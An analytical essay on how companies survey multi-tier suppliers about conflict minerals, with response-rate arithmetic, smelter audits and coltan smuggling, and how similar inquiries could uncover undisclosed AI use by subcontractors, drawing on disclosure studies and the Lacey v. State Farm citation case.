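Everyone on the list gets the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, maintained by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. On it, the supplier states whether its products need any of the metals, whether it has a sourcing policy, which smelters it and its own suppliers use, and how many of those suppliers have answered. Because so many customers use the form, a supplier can fill it in once for the whole company and send everyone the same copy. Software can also check the replies for contradictions. For example, Corning's *Form SD* (2026) reports that in the glassmaker's own survey, a supplier cannot logically give definite answers to certain questions if it has not heard from all its sources.

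Few tier-1 suppliers know which smelter their metal came from, so they have to pass the question on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, illustrated this with two diagrams in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2013). The first shows metal moving from the smelter through several tiers of component makers to a tier-1 supplier, and then to the manufacturer whose name is on the product. The second shows the questions passing from the manufacturer back through each tier to the smelter, as in the earlier example of the laptop company.

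Consultants and industry associations told GAO that companies had trouble identifying suppliers beyond tier 1. Companies often learn only what percentage of tier 2 suppliers gave information to tier 1. Most of Xylem's suppliers reported having information from at least 75 percent of their own suppliers. Many of the firms that replied to UFP Industries, a maker of timber products, put the figure below 75 percent or wrote "unknown" (UFP Industries, *Form SD*). The pump maker Gorman-Rupp follows up with any supplier that has heard from fewer than half of its own suppliers (Gorman-Rupp, *Form SD*). These percentages don't show which firms failed to reply or what they made.

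UFP's survey ran from September 2025 to early May 2026. Its service provider sent suppliers reminders every three weeks until January and weekly afterward, so a firm that never replied would have received about 20 messages. UFP also sent a shorter request to suppliers that had reported none of the metals the year before, so they could just confirm that nothing had changed.

When suppliers miss the deadline or send incomplete forms, Allegion's team phones them, emails them from private accounts, and asks purchasing managers who know them to step in. Some of these managers are based in the supplier's region. If that fails, the team looks online for a policy or filing published by the supplier. At Corning, staff write to suppliers who have ignored the contractor running the survey.

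Replacing the supplier is the last resort. Vistance Networks, a maker of network equipment formerly called CommScope, refers unresponsive suppliers to its purchasing team and then names them in a report to managers, who decide whether to look for another source (*Form SD*, 2026). Xylem says only that it "may assess if replacing that supplier is feasible". Corning warns suppliers that it may remove them from its active list.

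### How many suppliers replied

Response rates for 2025 vary widely. Disney's conflict-minerals report has the highest, with all 91 of the merchandise suppliers surveyed returning the form.

| Company | Main products | Suppliers asked | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | Retail merchandise | 91 | 91 (100%) |
| Vistance Networks | Network equipment | Not given | 99% |
| Corning | Specialty glass, optical fibre | 205 | 187 (91%) |
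| Xylem | Pumps, water meters | 3,203 | About 47% |
| UFP Industries | Timber products, shop fixtures | 105 | 38 valid forms (36%) |

Low response rates can persist beyond the early years of supplier surveys. Xylem's rate fell from 54.8 percent a year earlier. For 2019, the truck-parts maker Wabco heard from 652 of 1,584 suppliers, or 41 percent, according to TTNews' *Trucking-Related Companies Find It Difficult to Identify 'Conflict Minerals' in Supply Chains*.

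UFP asked about as many firms as Disney and got the worst result in the table, so the number of suppliers does not explain the differences by itself. The companies' own explanations point more to the kind of suppliers they have. Xylem blamed its low rate partly on suppliers to a business it bought in 2023, and partly on a wide range of suppliers with uneven resources, many of them not subject to the rule. Allegion wrote that many of its suppliers are private firms that may lack the money and staff to answer. Corning noted that many of its larger suppliers file with the SEC themselves, and so presumably already have the information. UFP gave no reason, but electrical parts are a sideline for the timber company, and it may not be an important customer of the firms that make them.

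An academic study points in a similar direction, although it covers what companies were able to declare rather than which suppliers answered. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016), Yong Kim and Gerald Davis examined the first round of minerals reports and found that companies with large, widely dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free.

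A high response rate can also depend on what the company counts. The remote-control maker Universal Electronics wrote to 213 suppliers, and its *Form SD* reported replies covering about 98 percent of the money it spent with them. That figure doesn't show how many of the 213 replied. Spending is a reasonable measure for metals, because a supplier that provides more parts probably provides more metal, but it would be a poor one for AI. Marco Buscaglia's fee for the summer supplement was probably a trivial part of anyone's budget, so a survey that covered 98 percent of spending could easily have left him out.

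Some suppliers reply without giving a usable answer. Of the 187 replies Corning received, 51 said the origin could not be determined and 7 failed the validity checks, so only 129 of the 205 suppliers, or 63 percent, gave a usable answer. Some of the others could not name smelters because they were still waiting for their own suppliers to respond.

Another problem is that many suppliers answer for their whole company. They list every smelter behind anything they sell, so the customer cannot tell which ones processed the metal in the parts it bought. As a result, the 38 firms that replied to UFP named 331 smelters and refiners, while the roughly 1,500 replies Xylem received contained only 366.

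### How much silence a company may accept

The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Do I need information from all my suppliers* says a company can complete its reasonable inquiry without a statement from every supplier, as long as it does not ignore warning signs that the metal not covered by statements may come from the DRC or its neighbours.

Many companies settled for far less than a complete set of replies. TheCorporateCounsel.net, a website for securities lawyers, polled its readers in 2014, around the time of the first filings. Its *Survey Results* show that 26 of 40 respondents would send questionnaires to tier 1, check any smelters named, and stop there if nothing pointed to the region, even without a full set of replies. Ten would keep pursuing the firms that had not replied, including at tier 2 and beyond, and the other four would do something else.

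In the poll, 32 of 39 respondents said that if tier-1 suppliers did not answer fully, they would call or email those suppliers again but not approach tier 2. Only four would go further down the chain. Respondents were much less sure what the law required. Asked whether a company that gave up after the first request would have met its duty, five said yes, eight said no, five were not sure, and three said it depended on what other companies were doing.

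The sample is small and the respondents chose to take part, so the proportions are rough. But the caution about tier 2 suppliers makes sense, because the company has no contract with them and often does not know their names. That caution also means that when suppliers lower down the chain do not answer, nobody at the top follows up.

### What non-response does to a chain of 105 firms

The published rates are for tier 1, and a longer chain loses many more answers. In this version of the 105-firm example, the prime contractor always cooperates, and each firm below it has a 0.8 probability of both answering for itself and passing the request on to its own suppliers.

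The buyer can expect answers from 5 × 0.8 = 4 of the 5 firms at tier 1. An answer from tier 2 requires two firms in a row to cooperate, so the expected number is 20 × 0.8² = 12.8, or about 13 of 20. An answer from tier 3 requires three, so the expected number is 80 × 0.8³ = 40.96, or about 41 of 80. The total is about 58 of 105, or 55 percent, even though four in five firms cooperate when asked.

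In general, with n₁ firms at tier 1, n₂ at tier 2 and so on, and a probability p for every firm,

expected answers = n₁p + n₂p² + n₃p³ + …

If the probability differs between tiers, p² becomes p₁p₂ and p³ becomes p₁p₂p₃. This is more realistic, because the buyer probably has less influence over more distant tiers. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 at the three tiers, the expected total drops to 42.

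If every tier replied at the 91 percent rate the table gives for Corning, the buyer would hear from about 82 of the 105 firms. At Xylem's 47 percent it would hear from 15, and at UFP's 36 percent from 8. These figures are only illustrations, because the companies measured response rates for tier 1, and lower tiers may reply more or less often.

The formula assumes that firms on the same path reply independently of each other. In practice, a reply from one firm may make a reply from the next more likely or less likely. It would be more likely if, for example, careful tier-1 firms choose careful subcontractors. In the extreme case, where each tier-1 firm and all the firms below it either all reply or all fail to reply, the buyer would expect 84 answers instead of 58. In a milder and more plausible case, every firm in half the branches replies with probability 0.95 and every firm in the other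 half with probability 0.65. The average probability is unchanged, and the expected total rises only to 63.

Failures can also cluster across branches, for example because all five tier-1 firms use the same overloaded compliance contractor. The average number of replies stays the same, but the result becomes much less predictable. If the five always reply or fail together, the buyer hears from no one in one inquiry out of five, and from about 72 firms in each of the other four. Even without clustering, the outcome depends heavily on a few firms. The chance that none of the five tier-1 firms fails is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, and each one that fails cuts the buyer off from 21 firms, including itself.

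A shared supplier is more likely to answer, because a request can reach it by more than one route. Suppose that tier 3 really consists of 40 firms, each working for two tier-2 firms in different branches. Each route gets the request to the shared firm with probability 0.64, so at least one does with probability 1 − 0.36² = 0.87. The firm itself replies with probability 0.8, so the buyer hears from it with probability 0.70, up from 0.51. The chain now has 65 separate firms, and the buyer can expect answers from about 45 of them, or 69 percent.

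Manufacturers commonly share many of their suppliers. GAO quoted estimates that the minerals rule covered nearly 6,000 companies with roughly 1,000 tier-1 suppliers each, but only 278,000 suppliers in total after duplicates were removed. If those figures are right, the average supplier serves more than 20 of the companies. It must therefore deal with many requests, which is one reason to have a standard form.

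The same arithmetic suggests that a buyer should chase silent tier-1 firms first. Persuading one to cooperate brings in about 14 answers on average, including those from the firms below it, compared with about 4 for a tier-2 firm and 1 for a tier-3 firm. So the companies in the 2014 poll that kept calling tier 1 were spending their time sensibly. If all five tier-1 firms in the example cooperated, the expected total would rise from 58 to 72. The answers still missing would be from tiers 2 and 3. A buyer could get some of them by obtaining the names of all 105 firms and writing to each directly, which would yield 84 answers in total if the firms still replied at a rate of 0.8. But a tier-3 firm may well ignore a letter from a company it has never heard of, and the prime contractor may not want to reveal whom it uses.

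### Asking about AI

A minerals inquiry can succeed even when many suppliers do not reply, because it aims to identify smelters. There are only a few hundred of them (GAO identified 278 in 2013 and put the worldwide total at nearly 500), and any supplier's reply may also name the ones behind a silent competitor's parts. This is probably why UFP's 38 suppliers named almost as many smelters as Xylem's 1,500. Replies about AI use do not overlap in this way. If a freelancer at tier 3 does not say whether she drafted a chapter with a chatbot, no other supplier's reply will contain that information. A response rate of 47 percent, which is tolerable for tin, would therefore be very poor for AI use.

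An inquiry about AI would also need a different list of suppliers, starting with service providers. Xylem and UFP take these firms off their lists and Allegion counts them as no concern, which is right for minerals because a service such as translation adds no tungsten to a product. Service providers include agencies, small consultancies and people working alone, who have no compliance staff to fill in forms and are less likely than Corning's larger suppliers to be under a similar duty.

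Small suppliers have some advantages, however. A person working alone can answer a question about her own work in a few minutes, without consulting anyone. Short contracts help too. Corning complains that its supplier agreements often run for three years or more and that it cannot add flow-down terms on its own, whereas a company that hires a freelancer for six weeks can put the question into the next contract. But the relationship may end before the reminders start, and a freelancer who has been paid and moved on has very little reason to answer, unlike a solder maker that wants next year's orders.

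Minerals inquiries are slow, and the law allows this. Companies report by the end of May or the start of June on the previous calendar year. In the 2014 poll, 19 of 37 respondents ran their inquiry once a year, and 10 of those ran it before the year ended and did not look for new products afterwards. This pace is acceptable for metal because, as Allegion points out, a supplier may be using stock bought several months earlier, so a smelter can properly stay on the supplier's form after the supplier has stopped buying there.

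An AI inquiry on that timetable would miss a job as short as Buscaglia's. Some answers would also go out of date faster than others. A supplier that says "We do not use AI" may start using it within weeks, while an answer about finished work, such as "I used ChatGPT to find the titles on this list", stays true. UFP's short request that a supplier confirm last year's answer still holds would therefore be a bad model for AI.

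Asking at each delivery, as suggested earlier, avoids the problem but means many more requests. If each of the 105 firms delivered once a month, they would have to answer 1,260 requests a year instead of 105, so each answer would have to be short.

A standard form would help, but there does not appear to be one for AI use that is nearly as widely accepted as the minerals template. The nearest equivalents are security questionnaires for firms that sell software or online services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published one on AI in 2025, and HECVAT, a vendor questionnaire used by American universities, now includes AI questions. A buyer can use them to find out how a vendor protects the data in its AI product, but not whether a subcontractor's researcher used someone else's product to write a literature review. A buyer who wants to know that has to draft its own questions,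 so a supplier with ten customers may get ten different forms.

A common form could borrow two features from the minerals template. The first is the question about how many of the supplier's own suppliers have answered, which at least shows the buyer that there is a gap below tier 1. Asking for the number of subcontractors on the particular job would be better, because the buyer would see "3 of 4" instead of a percentage for the whole company. The second is the automatic check for contradictions, which should prevent a firm that has heard from only 3 of its 4 subcontractors from stating that nobody used AI on the work.

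The proviso about warning signs would also matter more. A foam supplier's silence about tungsten means very little. But most organisations in McKinsey's survey already used AI regularly, so silence from a writing or software firm gives little reason to assume that it used none.

A company that commissions a report can make a short note on AI use part of the delivery and treat the work as unfinished until the note arrives. This is harder for a manufacturer like Xylem, whose factories need the pump parts even if a form is missing. Each firm in the report's supply chain can set the same condition for its own subcontractors, so the buyer need not know who is at tier 3. This should raise the response rate at every link. If the probability in the example rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the buyer could expect 79 answers instead of 58. The condition also gives freelancers who are waiting to be paid a reason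 to write "none" so that they can send the invoice.

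## Whether suppliers who answer tell the truth about AI

A supplier that wrongly writes "we did not use AI" may not know what its staff or freelancers did, or it may know and hide it. Better record-keeping can fix the first problem but not the second, so a buyer who wants truthful answers has to work out which one it faces.

Nobody appears to have measured either problem among subcontractors. The closest evidence comes from employees, academic authors who must declare AI use to a journal, and online workers paid by the task.

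### What managers may not know

A manager usually signs a firm's attestation but has seldom done the work. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 57 percent admitted using AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own or avoiding any mention of it, though this includes people who did so only rarely. Some 56 percent had used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Among those who used AI, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer supplied. Much of this use would not appear in the firm's records.

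The researchers asked only about intentional use and told respondents to leave out AI that runs in the background, as in email filters and search engines. An employer that asked its staff the same question would miss this background AI even if everyone answered honestly.

Newer surveys give widely different figures. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers have used an AI tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. In a survey of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe, 32.5 percent admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

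The surveys asked different people different questions, so the spread in their results is not surprising. Hiding a tool from an employer is also different from hiding it from the employer's client. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that a typical manager knows about all the AI use on a job. WalkMe's figure may have fallen because workers have become more open, or because fewer of them now see AI-assisted work as something they need to admit.

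### What authors tell journals

Academic publishing is a useful comparison because many journals now require disclosure of AI use, and researchers can estimate actual use from the text itself. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70 percent had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1 percent, disclosed AI help with the writing.

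The share of papers disclosing AI use had risen to 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025. But He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17 percent of papers used it. AI use grew as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

The 40-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates concealment. He and Bu's method estimates AI use for large groups of papers, and it can't distinguish using a chatbot to write a section from using one to correct the grammar. Many publishers do not ask authors to declare copy-editing, as *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes, so some authors who disclosed nothing were following the rules. He and Bu also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or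 submission form that readers never see.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) avoids some of these difficulties by requiring authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detection tool over 46,500 abstracts submitted to the association's ten journals. It flagged 23 percent of those from 2024, compared with 0.22 percent of those from before ChatGPT. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use. That is much better than 1 in 40, which suggests that requiring everyone to answer is worthwhile, but most users still did not disclose their AI use when the publisher asked them directly.

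The form of the question also seems to affect disclosure. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (November 2026) found explicit statements of AI use in 1.1 percent of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7 percent in 2025. In 2025, the share was 7.0 percent at Elsevier, 1.4 percent at IEEE and zero at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier gives authors a ready-made sentence with blanks for the tool and the purpose, which probably explains part of its higher rate.

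Computer scientists disclose far more. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found statements about AI use in 40 percent of the papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, and in 64 percent of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In some of the ICLR statements, the authors say they used no AI, so the share who reported using it is lower than 64 percent.

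The authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, while the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure mattered more when AI helped design the research. People seem most willing to admit the uses that embarrass them least. Suppliers will probably do the same, so a reply that mentions only grammar checking does not rule out other uses.

### What online workers admit

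Workers on sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk answer surveys and do small tasks for clients they never meet. Of the groups researchers have studied, they are the most similar to tier 3 freelancers.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. Other workers saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, not which ones. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it gives an estimate of AI use without exposing anyone. This method gave 14.2 percent, too close to 11.3 percent to show that anonymity made people more honest.

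The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with their Prolific records. Of these workers, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

The two groups differ, so they can be compared only roughly. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4 percent of those had used it on a study, the true figure for everyone surveyed would be at least 0.63 × 0.684 = 43 percent, three or four times what they admitted. This estimate is probably too high, since the 408 had submitted about 1,750 studies each and so had many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. Because anonymity made so little difference, some of the gap may also come from people who forgot an occasional use or did not think it counted.

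In the same data, only 1 percent of the 712,930 submissions involved ChatGPT, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of those. So a worker's "no" about one task would usually have been true, even though most of the 408 had used AI at some point. This is another reason for buyers to ask about the job rather than the firm.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared workers' answers about AI use with their behaviour on the same task. They gave 250 people a survey about drones, recorded copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect payment. All 150 Prolific workers said no, although the researchers suspected 5 of them of using it. On Mechanical Turk, in the group that could copy and paste freely, the researchers suspected 41 of 49 workers. Of those 41, 19 admitted using AI and 22 denied it.

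That puts the denial rate at just over half. The researchers could not confirm their suspicions, and Mechanical Turk has a poor reputation for data quality. But a denial rate of about half, even with payment guaranteed, is a reasonable starting assumption for distant workers who have little to gain from honesty.

### Why honesty costs a supplier something

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who did not. The tasks ranged from communications to analytics and art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In the experiment closest to a supplier's position, clients' trust in a graphic designer fell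 by 20 percent when the designer admitted to AI help.

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because people see AI-assisted work as less legitimate. Softer wording did not remove the effect, and neither did making disclosure mandatory. This suggests that a buyer will think less of a supplier that discloses AI use, even when the contract requires it to.

Exposure is worse. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann wrote that trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use. A supplier deciding what to write therefore has a simple calculation to make. Let D be the cost of disclosing, E the cost of exposure, and q the chance that the buyer finds out. Keeping quiet pays as long as

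q × E < D.

If a supplier loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing, it loses less on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The Sun-Times and Deloitte cases suggest that the chance is normally well below that when the work contains no obvious errors. This calculation ignores conscience, which will lead many people to tell the truth anyway. It also ignores the fear of losing the next contract, which may matter more than any loss of trust measured in an experiment.

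In some experiments, disclosing AI use did not reduce trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite one by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI when they saw no disclosure, and a disclosure settled their suspicions and raised their trust. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by an AI as the clearest. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found in an experiment on news readers that some disclosures did not reduce trust and that the effect depended on how much detail they gave.

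The results are easier to reconcile if the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on what the audience already assumes. A client who believes a designer worked by hand learns something unwelcome from a disclosure, but a reader who already suspects AI may be relieved to learn that it only did the editing. As AI use becomes normal, more buyers should already suspect it, and the penalty should shrink.

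### Whether penalties change the answers

A buyer can also threaten to penalize suppliers who don't disclose AI use. ICLR announced that it would reject papers that relied extensively on language models without disclosing it, and nearly two-thirds of its submissions included a statement about AI use. This is the highest rate in any of these studies, which is consistent with the idea that a credible threat works. But computer scientists are also unusually comfortable with AI, and there is no comparable group of ICLR submissions written without the threat.

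Other results are less encouraging. Evanko and Di Natale found that the number of suspect reviews at the AACR's journals fell after the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, then began climbing again. ICML, another machine-learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers say whether they would accept a no-AI rule. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the rule broke it, in 795 reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers as punishment. Their check caught mainly careless users, so the real number of violations was probably higher. But the 795 reviews were only about 1 percent of the total, and most reviewers who agreed to the rule may well have kept it.

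Penalties for undisclosed AI use are unlikely to do much if clients don't apply them. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which a Prolific worker had used ChatGPT against a study's explicit instructions and the client had decided whether to pay. Clients had paid for all 60. Some clients do reject the work when they notice AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who use crowd workers. Of the 44 who had seen AI-written answers, about 39 percent had rejected the work, and only 9 had heard about the AI from a worker who volunteered it.

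Bans may lead staff to hide their AI use. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67 percent of employees whose organisation banned generative AI had put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. Organisations with sensitive data may be more likely to impose a ban, so this doesn't prove that bans cause the behaviour. But given these figures, a supplier's strict policy is poor evidence that its staff use no AI.

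A polite request may work on people inclined to cooperate. Xu and Malkin asked one group of 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, without enforcing it, and suspected none of them of using it, compared with 4 of 50 in the ordinary group. The groups are too small to settle whether the request worked, but adding a sentence to the instructions takes little effort.

The most promising approach for a buyer is to permit ordinary AI use and penalize suppliers only for hiding it. This lowers D and raises E. A flat ban like King Features' raises D.

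### What AI vendors tell governments

Companies that sell AI have no reason to hide that they use it, but their answers to governments are still thin. This suggests that even a willing supplier may leave out much of what a buyer wants to know. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied this form in *Disclosure or Marketing?* They interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 public officials, and two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms.

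Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on that subject. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and most of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure.

Some vendors limited their answers because the completed forms are public and they feared competitors would read them. "That's our edge", one said of the company's methods. Small firms without legal staff worried most about public-records laws. Others treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition mostly checked that vendors had answered every question, so they had little reason to give better answers.

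Other vendors could not say more, often because they build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI, and do not know what data went into it. Several suggested replacing the open question with a standard list of common models to choose from.

The forms were voluntary and covered the design of AI products, which is harder to describe than whether someone used a chatbot on a report. But two lessons carry over. A buyer can promise to keep answers confidential, which removes the fear of publication, although a tier-2 firm may still hesitate to describe its methods to a tier-1 firm that could copy them and do the work itself. A buyer should also accept "I don't know which model this product uses" as an answer, because a supplier who can only answer "yes" or "no" will often guess.

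One official told the researchers that a vendor had given a useful but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". A tier-3 firm has no relationship with the buyer, so whoever hired it would have to make it feel safe.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Both failures occurred in a chain of two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, that represented Jacqueline Lacey in a California suit against her insurer. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, described what happened in an order of 5 May (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

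A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the text. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that AI had produced the outline, and they did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two cited authorities did not exist.

Wilner received the brief on 14 April. He could not find two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent back a version that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, the firm thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI. Wilner learned the cause only after he ordered the lawyers to explain, and they filed sworn statements on 18 April.

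Until Wilner's email, K&L Gates was like a prime contractor that honestly doesn't know its subcontractor used AI. The email gave the firm good reason to ask where the research had come from, but the firm sent the court a corrected document instead of an explanation. Wilner considered this perhaps the worst part of the affair. He threw out the briefs, refused the evidence Lacey's lawyers had sought, and ordered the two firms to pay a combined $31,100. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies, so he did not penalize them.

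The order made each firm liable for the whole sum, so K&L Gates could not avoid paying by blaming Ellis George. American lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which resembles the reasonable-inquiry standard in the minerals rule. Here the requirement had consequences for a firm that failed to ask a colleague one question. The threat of a penalty also brought out the truth within four days. Few commercial buyers can demand sworn statements, but they can write a contract that makes the prime contractor liable for AI use it never asked about. As in the other cases, though, the tracing began when someone looked up references and could not find them.

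### How much a "no" is worth

Suppose 40 percent of suppliers use AI on a job and half of those deny it. Out of 100 suppliers, 60 do not use AI and say no, 20 use it and say yes, and 20 use it and say no. In total, 80 suppliers say no and 20 of them are lying, so a supplier that says no still has a 25 percent chance of using AI.

If u is the share of suppliers that use AI and d is the share of users that deny it, then

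chance that a "no" is false = ud / (1 − u + ud).

This assumes that no supplier falsely claims to have used AI. If ten suppliers say no, each has a 25 percent chance of having used AI anyway, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them used AI is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The result depends heavily on how common AI use is.

| Suppliers using AI on the job | Users who deny it | Chance that one "no" is false | Chance that at least one "no" in ten is false |
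|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 69% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 94% |
| 40% | 75% | 33% | 98% |
| 88% | 50% | 79% | Almost 100% |

The first row uses the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found for single Prolific submissions, and the last uses McKinsey's figure for organisations that regularly use AI somewhere in their business. A "no" is nearly always true for a task that people rarely give to AI, but in a trade where almost everyone uses AI, it lowers the chance of AI use only from 88 to 79 percent.

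Both missing replies and false denials can keep a buyer from learning that a subcontractor used AI. If each firm cooperates with probability 0.8, as assumed earlier, an answer from a tier-3 firm reaches the buyer with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If a tier-3 firm that used AI admits it half the time, the buyer learns of it with probability 0.512 × 0.5, or about 26 percent.

At the 40 percent rate, 42 of the 105 firms would use AI. About 12 would tell the buyer, roughly as many would deny it, and the rest would not reply. The true result may be worse, because firms hiding their AI use are probably less likely to reply.

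The buyer can improve these odds by getting more replies or more honest ones. At tier 3, raising cooperation from 0.8 to 0.9 at every link increases the chance of learning about a user from 26 to 36 percent, and cutting denials from half to a quarter increases it to 38 percent. At tier 1, the same increase in cooperation raises the chance only from 40 to 45 percent, while the cut in denials raises it to 60 percent. So a buyer should concentrate on getting honest answers from its nearest suppliers, but further down the chain, getting more replies matters almost as much.

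A denial rate of one half can arise even if fewer than half the firms lie. Suppose 70 percent of employees who use AI tell their manager, and managers who know pass it on 70 percent of the time. The firm's answer would then include only 49 percent of the uses (0.7 × 0.7). If the people who did the work filled in the note on AI use themselves, and 70 percent did so honestly, the buyer's chance of learning about a tier-3 user would rise from 25 to 36 percent.

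## Checking the answers against independent evidence

A buyer who cannot tell whether a supplier's "no" is true needs evidence beyond the supplier's own answers. Companies that trace metals get this evidence from a few hundred smelters in the middle of the supply chain. AI use has no obvious equivalent to the smelters, so most of the available checks start from the finished work.

### Why companies check smelters

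Companies usually check where their tin comes from by matching the smelter names on suppliers' forms to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's list of smelters that have passed an audit. Hardly any trace the tin link by link back to a mine. The names need cleaning before they can be matched. L.B. Foster, which makes railway products, received thousands of alleged smelter names for its 2022 filing and reduced them to 335 verified ones.

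The matching usually leaves some smelters unverified. Donaldson, a maker of filters, counted 352 smelters in a 2024 filing. Of these, 225 conformed to the Initiative's standard, 7 were at some stage of an audit, 29 did not conform and 91 had not enrolled. Colgate-Palmolive heard from every supplier it surveyed for its 2026 filing, yet only 67 percent of the smelters they named were conformant or active in the audit programme. Some of the remaining third may have no connection to Colgate-Palmolive's products, because suppliers often list the smelters for everything they sell.

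Smelters are a choke point partly because there are few of them. They are also the last place where anyone can connect metal with a mine, because smelting mixes ore from many sources. Manufacturers' combined leverage reaches the smelter but weakens further upstream (Gabos 2026, *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*). One audit of a smelter also serves all its customers. If each of the nearly 6,000 companies in GAO's estimate had audited all 278 smelters that GAO identified in 2013, that would have taken about 1.7 million audits.

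The auditors walk through the plant, interview managers, review documents and test a sample of transactions. Reviewers then go over the report three times, and a smelter that falls short gets a plan to correct the problem. In the programme's early days, according to NAEM's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Yields As Many Questions As Answers* (2014), auditors used the smelter's records to find the country of origin of every lot received in the previous 12 months. For ore from the DRC or from known smuggling routes, they also checked mine licences and every change of hands.

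Most smelters are audited every year, but some go three years between audits, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Facilities Lists*, which also calls the audits "backward-looking". A pass means that the smelter has adequate systems for spotting and handling risks in its supply, but it does not certify the metal. The Initiative's *Further information about RMAP conformance* states this and adds that no audit of this kind can guarantee the absence of risk. Many buyers still treat the list as a guarantee.

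### Smuggled ore in audited smelters

The hardest recent test of these audits involves coltan, the ore of tantalum. Mines around Rubaya in the eastern DRC supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum, and M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured them in April 2024. UN experts estimated that smugglers then took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month into Rwanda. In *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), the campaign group Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan exports between January 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed their audits in 2024 and 2025, but Global Witness concluded that at least four had probably processed coltan from Rubaya.

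One of the four, Ulba in Kazakhstan, confirmed buying from a Hong Kong trader that the US later sanctioned over conflict minerals. It denied that the coltan was linked to the conflict and said it had stopped buying from the region in May 2024. Three Chinese smelters also denied wrongdoing.

Global Witness explains convincingly how an honest auditor could miss the problem. A smelter that buys from a high-risk area has to check whether the mine could plausibly have produced the ore. But neither the smelter nor its auditor usually knows who else buys from the same mine. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and an exporter sells 8 tonnes a month in the mine's name to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees 8 tonnes from a mine that can produce 10, and finds nothing wrong. Only someone with all three sets of records would notice that the mine had apparently sold 24 tonnes a month.

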